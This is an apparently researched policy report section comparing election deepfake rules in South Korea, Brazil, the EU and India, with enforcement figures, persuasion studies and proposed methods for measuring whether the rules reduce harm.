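In South Korea's 2022 presidential campaign, the conservative candidate Yoon Suk Yeol had an official AI avatar that gave cheeky answers to voters' questions and was popular with people in their twenties and thirties. Attitudes changed that June, when some of his party's local candidates used a Yoon avatar to fake endorsements from him. The National Election Commission could do little because the law contained no penalty.

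In late 2023, South Korea's parliamentary committee first leaned towards allowing AI content with a label. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026), it moved towards a ban after one member, Jang Dong-hyeok, argued that fake videos were hard to define and easy to abuse. The committee looked at California's 60-day restriction but settled on 90 days. It took that figure from an existing rule on when legislators must stop publishing reports of their work, which has little to do with how long a fake video does harm.

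Article 82-8 of South Korea's Public Official Election Act has applied since January 2024. In the 90 days before an election, it bans making, editing, distributing, showing or posting AI-made sound, images or video for campaigning if they are hard to distinguish from reality, even with a label. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won (about $7,000 to $34,000). Before that period, the law allows realistic AI material if it is labelled.

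South Korea's ban lasts far longer than Brazil's blackout of about four days, but it covers a narrower range of content. Brazil's blackout includes labelled cartoons as well as realistic fakes. The Korean ban also applies to making the material, so a campaign that generated an avatar of its own candidate in April for a June election would have committed the offence even if it never used the avatar.

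The Commission reads "hard to distinguish" broadly. In April 2025 it told website operators and chatbot companies that a video was illegal if there was even a slight chance that voters would mistake it for real, as Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited* reported. It also warned voters that they could be punished for posting a cloned voice of a candidate they supported, according to 김's *6·3 제21대 대통령선거에서 지지하는 예비후보자의 딥보이스 음성 또는 딥페이크 이미지를 제작해*.

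The Korean Commission searches for fakes itself, whereas Brazil's judges mostly wait for a complaint. For the June 2026 local elections, it had a team of 440 people working on false information and defamation. Staff first examine posts by eye and ear, then run detection software, and finally ask AI experts about doubtful cases. They ask platforms to delete illegal posts, and the law requires platforms to comply without delay, though they may object afterwards. Group chats on the messaging app KakaoTalk are largely hidden from the Commission, as WhatsApp groups are from the authorities in Brazil.

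| Election | Posts the Commission acted on | People police investigated | People referred to prosecutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, April 2024 | 388 | Not given | Not given |
| President, June 2025 | 10,510 | 26 | 3 |
| Local, June 2026 | 10,319 by 27 May | 87 | 26 |

The Commission's count for 2026 ends a week before the vote, when the Interior Ministry released it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*. The count had been 8,832 a week before the release, so it was rising by about 212 a day and, at that rate, would have passed the 2025 total the day after the release.

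The 2025 and 2026 figures count deletion requests, so they don't show how many posts were removed or how long removal took. The increase from 388 to more than 10,000 in fourteen months probably reflects both cheaper AI tools and more intensive searching by the Commission. Still, the figures show that the threat of prison hasn't made deepfakes rare.

Very few of these posts lead to anything worse than deletion. By 20 May 2026 the Commission had issued 32 warnings, made two criminal complaints and asked for one investigation, or about one such step for every 250 deletion requests. That restraint is sensible when many of the people posting are candidates' supporters. An official told Korea JoongAng Daily that supporters often complain about interference with harmless posts. In one case that May, thousands of people saw an AI picture of a man who looked like the parliamentary candidate Cho Kuk,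 seen from behind as he carried shopping through a market. His campaign denied making the picture, and it is hard to identify anyone it harmed.

Police closed their cases from the June election when the six-month time limit expired on 3 December. They had investigated 8,192 people for all election offences, a record, as 최 reported in *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가* (2026). Deepfake suspects were about 1 percent of the total. Police sent 30 percent of the deepfake suspects to prosecutors, up from 12 percent in 2025 and close to the 32 percent for election suspects in general. The total may have risen partly because 2026 was the first election in which police handled every election-offence investigation themselves.

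In a more serious case, police searched offices of the South Gyeongsang provincial government six days after the vote over allegations that the governor-elect's camp had used public resources to make a deepfake, according to Asia Business Daily's *Police Raid Gyeongnam Provincial Office Over 'Deepfake and Election Interference' Allegations*. Such a search can recover project files that no platform or AI developer holds.

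The courts are slower. In February 2026 a man hoping to become mayor of a district in Ulsan posted a fake news report that *Time* magazine had chosen him to lead the district. AI had produced the newsreader's face and voice. The Commission filed a complaint on 9 February, and he withdrew two weeks later. In December, 이 (2026) reported in *타임 표지에 예비후보 얼굴 합성했다가”…딥페이크 선거운동 첫 고발, 유죄 판결* that the Ulsan District Court had fined him 2 million won.

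이 describes this as the first complaint under a separate provision that increases the penalty for election lies told with deepfakes. That fits better than Korea JoongAng Daily's description of it as the first complaint to police since the deepfake provisions entered the law. The Commission had already taken action against three people over the 2025 presidential election, according to OECD's *Korean Election Commission Takes Legal Action Over Deepfake Election Ads* (2025). MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) describes another first, in which a local branch of the Commission fined two people 5 million won each. Those fines were probably for missing labels, since courts impose the criminal penalties.

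It looks odd that the man who lied about *Time* has to pay 2 million won, while a supporter who posts a truthful, labelled AI video in the last 90 days before an election faces a statutory minimum fine of 10 million won. The smaller fine is still a serious penalty, because anyone with a final fine of 1 million won or more for an election offence cannot stand for office for five years.

Open Net Korea, a digital rights group, asked the Constitutional Court in October 2025 to strike down the ban. The group objected in *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025) that the ban applies even to a video that is true, labelled and made with the consent of the person shown. It argued that the older offence of spreading false facts about candidates already covers the harmful cases. The *Time* case gives that argument some support, because the lie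 made the video criminal.

The complaint appears to be still pending. On 26 November 2026 the same court struck down an old ban on handing out election-related documents in the 180 days before a vote, because it restricted political speech too much. 장 (2026) noted in *‘과잉금지 원칙’ 꺼내든 헌재… 정치적 표현의 자유 영역 넓혔다* that the ruling doesn't directly affect the current version, which lasts 120 days. The ruling also doesn't address deepfakes, and a realistic one can deceive people in a way that a leaflet usually can't. Still, since the court found the document ban excessive, it may want a good reason for a 90-day ban that covers even labelled avatars.

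Article 82-8 targets people who campaign. A company that only supplies a video generator has no campaign purpose, so the ban doesn't clearly apply to it. The AI Basic Act, a general law in force since 22 January 2026, fills part of the gap. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users that they are using it and label its output. If the output is hard to tell from reality, the notice must be clear. Large foreign companies must name a representative in the country, which avoids some of the trouble Brazil has had in reaching them.

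The Ministry of Science and ICT, not the Election Commission, enforces this law. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Developers therefore had a duty to label during the June 2026 elections but faced no immediate prospect of a fine, while a volunteer who used their tools risked prison even if the developer had labeled the content.

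### The four systems compared

| | Brazil | European Union | India | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules | The electoral court, under laws passed by Congress | EU legislators; the Commission adds guidelines | The IT ministry for companies; the Election Commission advises parties | Parliament |
| AI developers | No voting advice or sexual images of candidates; large services file plans | Mark synthetic output | Label output, embed metadata, block deceptive fakes of real people | Label output |
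| Platforms | Remove illegal fakes and copies | Assess and reduce risks to elections, if very large | Remove unlawful posts; large networks also ask users, check and label | Delete posts on request |
| Campaigns and supporters | Label AI content; no deepfakes; nothing new around voting day | Disclose deepfakes, except in personal use | Parties label content and keep records | No realistic AI content for 90 days; label it before then |
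| Time to remove a post | "Immediately", or at least 24 hours after a judge's order | No fixed time | 3 hours after an order; 2 after a complaint of impersonation | "Without delay" after a request |
| Who enforces | Electoral judges | National regulators and the Commission | The ministry, other officials and courts | The Election Commission, police and courts |
| Known results | 9,571 cases on disinformation and digital propaganda by 1 October 2026, not all about AI; R$7.5 million fine for Meta | Marking duty fully in force only since 2 December 2026 | No official count found | More than 10,000 deletion requests in each of the last two elections; few prosecutions |

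India's written rules demand the most of developers, because only India requires them to block deceptive fakes of real people. The EU demands less but will probably change more products, because a regulator there can fine a developer directly, without arguing about whether the developer is an intermediary.

Brazil gives its electoral authority the most responsibility: it writes the rules, reviews the companies' plans and decides the cases. South Korea's Commission has less power but does more of the daily work. Ballot papers ran short at dozens of polling stations on 3 June 2026, and within days the Commission was under criminal investigation, as Jung (2026) reported in *Election commission faces probe, major overhaul*. Voters who think the Commission mishandled the election have less reason to trust its judgments about which videos are fake.

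## Evidence on whether the rules and policies reduce harm

People who say that a deepfake rule works may mean that campaigns and supporters post fewer illegal fakes, that fewer people see them, or that the fakes change fewer beliefs and votes. They may also mean that the rule itself caused the improvement. Any one of these claims can be true without the others. If half of Brazil's fakes disappeared by 2028, but they were all clumsy ones that nobody watched, voters would see about as many fakes as before. If they disappeared because developers had improved their filters for commercial reasons, the electoral court's rules would have caused little of the decline.

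| Claim | Data it needs | What Brazil had in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| There is less unlawful synthetic content | A random sample of political posts, including removed ones, checked against one legal definition | Counts of posts that researchers went looking for |
| It reaches fewer people | The number of different people who saw each post and its copies | Public view counts for some posts |
| It changes fewer beliefs or votes | A comparison of voters who saw a fake with similar voters who didn't | Experiments from other countries |
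| The rules or policies caused the difference | A comparison group, or a moment when only the rule changed | Two blackout windows that researchers could still study |

### Counts in Brazil

The AI in Elections Observatory, a project of Aláfia Lab and Data Privacy Brasil, keeps the longest-running record. For the 2024 municipal elections, its staff searched platforms, news reports and fact-checks from 16 August to 6 October. Data Privacy Brasil's *AI in the 2024 Brazilian elections* says the expected mass use of AI did not happen. Campaigns with little money used AI for jingles and other material, and members of the public made deepfakes that mostly had little impact.

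This method finds cases that somebody has already noticed. Data Privacy Brasil had particular trouble detecting AI in audio sent through messaging apps, so the count could easily have missed a cloned voice shared in one small town's WhatsApp groups. DFRLab and NetLab UFRJ's *Lessons from the pre-campaign* (2024) tested several ways of finding electoral deepfakes and warned before the vote that the spread of these deepfakes would be difficult to measure.

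The observatory found 413 political uses of AI on social networks between 1 January and 15 August 2026, or 1.8 a day, according to Bahia Notícias' *Lula foi alvo de 1 em cada 4 conteúdos com IA*. It classified 81 percent as deepfakes, and 63 percent had no AI label. Half of the cases were on Instagram.

Crítica's *Flávio e PL lideram uso indevido de IA, diz observatório* (2026) reported that the observatory counted 163 of the 413 as disinformation and the other 250 as satire. About 335 (81 percent) were deepfakes, so even if every piece of disinformation was a deepfake, at least half of the deepfakes were satire. Quoting only the 81 percent figure would make the campaign sound much more deceptive than it was.

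Caniato (2026), in *Políticos e apoiadores postam mais de 400 conteúdos por dia*, reported a figure more than 200 times the observatory's daily average. The figure came from the Instituto Democracia em Xeque, which monitored posts by politicians and their supporters. The two groups probably counted different things, since the observatory documents individual cases and a broad monitor also picks up routine campaign pictures.

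The most detailed count for the official campaign comes from VigIA, a project of the fact-checking agency Lupa. Its researchers collected 1,941 suspicious political posts between 16 August and 28 September and had analysed 972 of them by the time of the report. They ran three detection tools with an AI laboratory at the State University of Campinas, then made their own judgement of the results. *Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições* (Bezerra, 2026) reports that 920 of the 972 posts involved AI.

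That success rate shows that Lupa was good at choosing suspicious posts, but it doesn't show how many AI posts looked too ordinary to arouse suspicion. A study by Lupa and the São Paulo university FAAP had already found at least 40 viral AI items between February and June. OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026) says detection tools often failed on them. The most convincing fakes are therefore the most likely to be missing from the totals.

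| | Observatory, 1 January to 15 August | VigIA, 16 August to 28 September |
|---|---|---|
| AI posts | 413 | 920 |
| Deepfakes | 81% | 60% |
| No AI label | 63% | 60% |
| Satire or humour | 60% | About 25% |
| From politicians, candidates or parties | 35% | About 25% |

VigIA's figures also suggest that campaigns labelled their AI posts more often than other users did, and that a smaller share of those posts were deepfakes. Official campaign accounts published about 225 of the 920 posts. Candidates and parties were responsible for 75 unlabelled posts and 29 deepfakes. If these categories cover the same accounts, campaigns labelled about two-thirds of their AI posts, while other users labelled about a third. On the same assumption, deepfakes made up 13 percent of campaigns' AI posts and about three-quarters of other users' AI posts.

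This could mean that the threat of losing office deterred candidates, that campaigns mostly wanted jingles and flattering pictures, or that they left the nastier material to supporters. Ordinary users, including anonymous ones, posted 525 of the 554 deepfakes, and some may have been working for a campaign, like the volunteer in the hospital example.

By 24 October, the day before the runoff, Lupa's total had reached 1,423 posts, 54 percent of them unlabelled, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026). That implies about 56 percent of the roughly 500 posts added since September had labels, compared with 40 percent of the earlier ones. Justice Bellizze's order to Meta to repair its labelling could have contributed to the increase, as could a change in who was posting. Some of the added posts may also be older ones that Lupa had not yet analysed in September.

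None of these figures counts illegal posts. VigIA's definition of a deepfake requires a real person who appears to say or do something that never happened. The TSE's definition also covers fictitious people but, since September, has required the result to be realistic. Bioni and colleagues, citing a report by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, had warned that rules on deepfakes are hard to apply consistently without working definitions, and the same problem makes counts hard to compare.

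The difference in definitions matters for some of the most popular videos. Bortolon (2026), in *Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok*, found that videos of AI-made "voters" announcing their choice for president had 7.4 million views by late August. Because these voters don't exist, the videos could break the TSE's deepfake ban without counting as deepfakes under VigIA's definition.

Fake endorsements by real people also drew millions of views and were the most frequent use of AI in the campaign, according to Verificado's *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026). View counts don't show how many people saw a clip, because one supporter who watches it ten times may add ten views, and the public count leaves out everyone who saw a copy on WhatsApp.

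The counts provide almost no information about whose tools made the posts, because detection software usually can't identify the generator. An electoral authority therefore can't use them to tell whether OpenAI's ban on campaigning or Google's rule against deception prevented anything, or whether most forgers used open-weight models that no company supervises.

### Counts in other elections

Researchers elsewhere also found fewer deceptive fakes in 2024 than many people had feared. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined cases that the magazine *Wired* had collected from elections around the world. They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. For the deceptive ones, they argued that someone could usually have made similar content cheaply without AI.

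The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, looked for viral AI disinformation and deepfakes in that summer's European campaigns. It found 16 cases in the British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. Like the Brazilian observatory, both projects recorded cases that had attracted attention, so they probably missed small or local ones.

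Britain had no law aimed specifically at election deepfakes, yet few spread widely there. An election can therefore have few prominent deepfakes without a ban, so their scarcity in Brazil's 2024 campaign doesn't by itself show that Brazil's rules worked. The countries differ in many ways, however, and one comparison can't show that the rules had no effect.

### How far fakes and AI arguments move opinion

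In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed some participants deepfake videos of invented scandals involving the American senator Elizabeth Warren and presented the same scandals to others as audio or text. In a sample of more than 5,700 Americans, nearly half of those who saw a deepfake believed the scandal had happened. The audio and text versions were about as convincing.

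If that also holds in Brazil, removing a deepfake will prevent less harm than the number of removals suggests, because the forger can spread the same lie in text. But the experiment dates from 2020, and a forger in 2026 can make a better video in minutes. Participants also saw the clip in a survey, where nobody they knew vouched for it, as someone might in a family WhatsApp group.

Researchers have measured larger effects from conversations with chatbots. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues told chatbots to argue for one of the leading candidates in three national elections. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

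| Election | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | A pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | Chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | Chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points |

The researchers estimated that the effect in the United States was about four times as large as that of the traditional video advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot had a smaller effect, moving likely Harris voters by about 1.5 points.

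In a larger British project, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested political issues instead of candidates. They had nearly 77,000 people discuss one of 707 issues with one of 19 AI models (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Further training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual had much less effect. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

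These results are hard to apply to a real campaign. Most participants who moved on the scale of support would still have voted as before, so a shift of 3.9 points does not mean that 3.9 percent of voters changed sides. Participants were also paid to read one side's case for several minutes, whereas a real voter can close the chat and the other campaign can reply.

Lula won Brazil's presidency by about 4.4 million votes, so about 2.2 million of his voters would have had to switch to Flávio Bolsonaro to change the result. On the generous assumptions that a deepfake reached 7.4 million different people, all of them Lula voters, and persuaded 1 percent to switch, it would have moved 74,000 votes. Changing the result would have taken about thirty such fakes, each persuading different people. In a race for a small town's council, where a few dozen votes can decide a seat, one fake might be enough.

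The evidence on chatbots gives Brazil a better reason to regulate voting advice than the lack of a penalty in paragraph 1-C would suggest. However, the researchers instructed their chatbots to persuade, while ChatGPT in ITS Rio's tests ranked candidates for someone who asked. Nobody has measured how many votes such a ranking changes.

Capoccia (2026), in *Le elezioni in Brasile sono sempre un laboratorio per la disinformazione*, found deepfakes of journalists and avatars of fake analysts on both sides of the campaign. But the loudest dispute after the runoff was about the extended polling hours. Bolsonaro based his case against the result on them, although his own camp had also asked for longer voting because of heavy rain. Even a perfect deepfake filter would not have affected that argument, because it did not depend on AI.

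### Harms that vote totals miss

Sexual deepfakes can do serious damage even if they don't change any votes. The observatory documented fake nude images of women candidates in several Brazilian municipalities in 2024. In 2026, its list of the most serious cases included manipulated images used to attack women, such as altered pictures of the federal deputy Erika Hilton and a deepfake of Michelle Bolsonaro, the former first lady.

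A count of AI posts gives a fake nude the same weight as a campaign jingle. It also misses many sexual deepfakes, because people share them in private groups or on pornographic sites that election monitors don't search. In 2024, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, searched such sites and found more than 35,000 mentions of sexual deepfakes of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women.

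A candidate targeted with sexual images may win her election but still spend weeks dealing with lawyers and police reports, stop posting videos of herself, or decide not to run again. To find out whether paragraph 1-C's ban on such images of candidates reduces this harm, researchers would need to survey candidates, including those who lost or withdrew. They could then compare women who had been targeted with similar women who had not. They should also survey women who considered running but didn't, though these women are much harder to find.

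Deepfakes also make it easier to deny real recordings. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph of her arrival at a Detroit airport. Many journalists had filmed the same crowd, so the claim was easy to disprove. Audio from a single source is harder to check, and a voter who has only the clip can't tell whether a denial is honest. Near the end of Gabon's 2023 campaign, recordings appeared that supposedly captured two opposition leaders discussing strategy, alliances and outside support, according to IVADO (2025).

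Politicians can gain support by falsely dismissing a real scandal as misinformation, a benefit researchers call the liar's dividend. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025) with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about real scandals or saw them on video, and some then read a claim by the politician that the story was misinformation. The false claim raised support for the politician among participants who had read about the scandal, but not among those who had seen it on video.

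The video result is reassuring, but the experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, when fewer people had seen a convincing fake. Public warnings about deepfakes may have made denials more believable since then. If so, the warnings would have caused harm that can't be measured by counting fakes.

Brazil's courts could measure part of this harm by noting each time a candidate claims that a damaging recording is AI-made and what the evidence later shows. After one election, researchers would know how often candidates made the claim falsely and whether doing so delayed the story until after the vote.

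### Arguing from a low count or a high one

TSE's *Relatório de Ações e Resultados Eleições 2024* says that the court's programme against disinformation strengthened society's trust in democratic institutions. The rules plausibly deterred deepfakes in the 2024 elections, since candidates knew about the ban and had a lot to lose. But a low count of deepfakes can also mean that campaigns saw little use for them, that the tools were still awkward to use, or that researchers missed the fakes.

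In 2026, more than half of the AI posts in Lupa's count had no label, and Spagnuolo found that the electoral courts received nearly three times as many cases on disinformation and digital propaganda as in 2022. These figures could mean that the rules are not reducing harm, but cases also increase when a court creates new grounds for complaint or lawyers become more willing to use them. South Korea's deletion requests also rose steeply after 2024, partly because its officials searched harder.

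The supply of fakes was also growing for reasons unrelated to the rules. The fact-checking agency Lupa recorded 308 percent more AI-made false content in Brazil in 2025 than in 2024, according to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026). Brazil held no regular election in 2025, so campaigning alone can't explain the rise. But fact-checkers choose what to check, so the rise may only reflect their growing interest in AI.

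Suppose that without any rule, one election would have 100 serious fakes and the next would have 400. If a new rule prevents half of the 400, researchers will count 200, twice as many as in the first election, even though the rule worked well. If the number of fakes instead falls from 100 to 50 because people tire of them, a rule that had no effect will appear to have halved it.

In the Brazilian figures, ordinary users ignore the label requirement about two-thirds of the time, so it is not informing most of the people who see their posts, whether or not it increased labeling. The figures also give some confidence that parties and candidates respond to rules more than anonymous users do. They don't show whether the deepfake ban reduced the number of fakes.

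### A study of the blackout window

The blackout window offers a better test than a comparison of whole elections, because the ban starts at a known hour while the candidates, the tools and the public stay the same. Researchers could collect new political posts from the week before the window opens and from the first day after it opens. If the ban works, the daily number of new synthetic posts that show candidates should fall sharply.

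They would need a comparison group, because people post more about politics as a vote approaches. Political posts made without AI could serve, since the blackout doesn't restrict them. The estimate is then the change in synthetic posts divided by the change in ordinary ones:

effect = (synthetic after ÷ synthetic before) ÷ (ordinary after ÷ ordinary before) − 1

For example, if synthetic posts fall from 400 a day to 260 while ordinary political posts rise from 10,000 to 13,000, the ratios are 0.65 and 1.3, and the effect is 0.65 ÷ 1.3 − 1, or −50 percent. A researcher who ignored the ordinary posts would report a fall of only 35 percent.

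The first 24 hours of the blackout are the most useful for measuring its effect, because the ban on boosting starts a day later and any fall in synthetic posts after that could come from either rule. Researchers would also have to check for a rush of posts on the Wednesday, in case campaigns published their AI videos a day early to beat the ban instead of dropping them.

Existing counts are too small to show whether the ban modestly reduced the number of AI posts. Lupa confirmed about 21 AI posts a day in the first six weeks of the campaign, and a daily count of that size commonly varies by four or five through chance. Researchers could probably detect a drop of half, but not a drop of a fifth. To detect the smaller drop, they would need a sample many times larger, and the people checking it shouldn't know which posts came from the ban period.

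The posts studied must also include those that platforms removed. If researchers collect posts a month later, they will miss the deleted fakes, and quick removal will look as if people had posted fewer of them. Quick removal and less posting are both worthwhile, but they call for different policies.

The blackout window opened twice in 2026, on 1 October and 22 October. Between those dates, Bellizze's order to Meta added a daily fine for breaking the blackout rule. TikTok and X were subject to the same rule but were not part of that case. If blackout violations fell more on Instagram than on TikTok and X between the first round and the runoff, that would be some evidence that a specific order with a fine works better than a general duty. It would not be conclusive, because Meta was also repairing its labelling at the time, and any company can change its software for unrelated reasons.

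Brazil's 2028 municipal elections would allow a randomized experiment. The TSE could choose half of the country's more than 5,000 municipalities at random and give campaigns there extra visits, reminders and simple guides to the AI rules. If those campaigns then posted fewer unlabelled fakes than campaigns elsewhere, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. No candidate would lose protection, because the rules would still apply everywhere, but for the same reason the experiment would measure only the effect of explaining the rules.

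Neither design would show whether fewer voters were deceived. To find out, researchers could recruit a panel of voters before the campaign, ask them to share what appears in their feeds, and question them several times about specific false claims. People who agree to share their feeds may be more careful than most, and those who see fakes may already dislike the person targeted. Questioning the same voters repeatedly would reduce the bias from that existing dislike but not remove it.

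### The data that companies would have to release

Only platforms can supply a proper sample of posts. For each election, they would need to give approved researchers a random selection of political posts, including removed ones, with these details:

- when the post went up, and when and why the platform removed it
- how many different accounts saw it before and after any action
- whether the file carried a C2PA record or a watermark, and whether the platform showed a label
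- how many copies the platform found and how long they stayed online

IDP recommended letting outsiders audit platforms' complaint channels using the volume of complaints, response times and measures taken. Those figures would show whether a platform acts quickly on what people report, but not how many fakes go unreported, so the random sample matters more.

AI developers hold the rest of the evidence. They could publish, for each week of the campaign, how many requests from Brazil named or depicted a candidate and what share their systems refused. Independent reviewers would need to check samples of both refused and completed requests, since a high refusal rate might mean that a filter was blocking lawful satire. Developers could also run their watermark detectors on the platforms' sample to give the first reasonable estimate of how many political fakes came from each company's tools. The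 estimate would miss files whose watermarks had not survived.

Some of this material is sensitive, but researchers could study it in a secure facility without taking names or private messages away. Digital fingerprints could replace sexual deepfakes so that nobody has to circulate the images again. WhatsApp could at least report totals for clips that recipients have already sent to its moderators.

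The TSE has little time to ask for data on 2026. The six-month duty to keep access logs from the first blackout window ends in April 2027, and companies may then delete them. The duty does not cover removed posts, which could disappear sooner.
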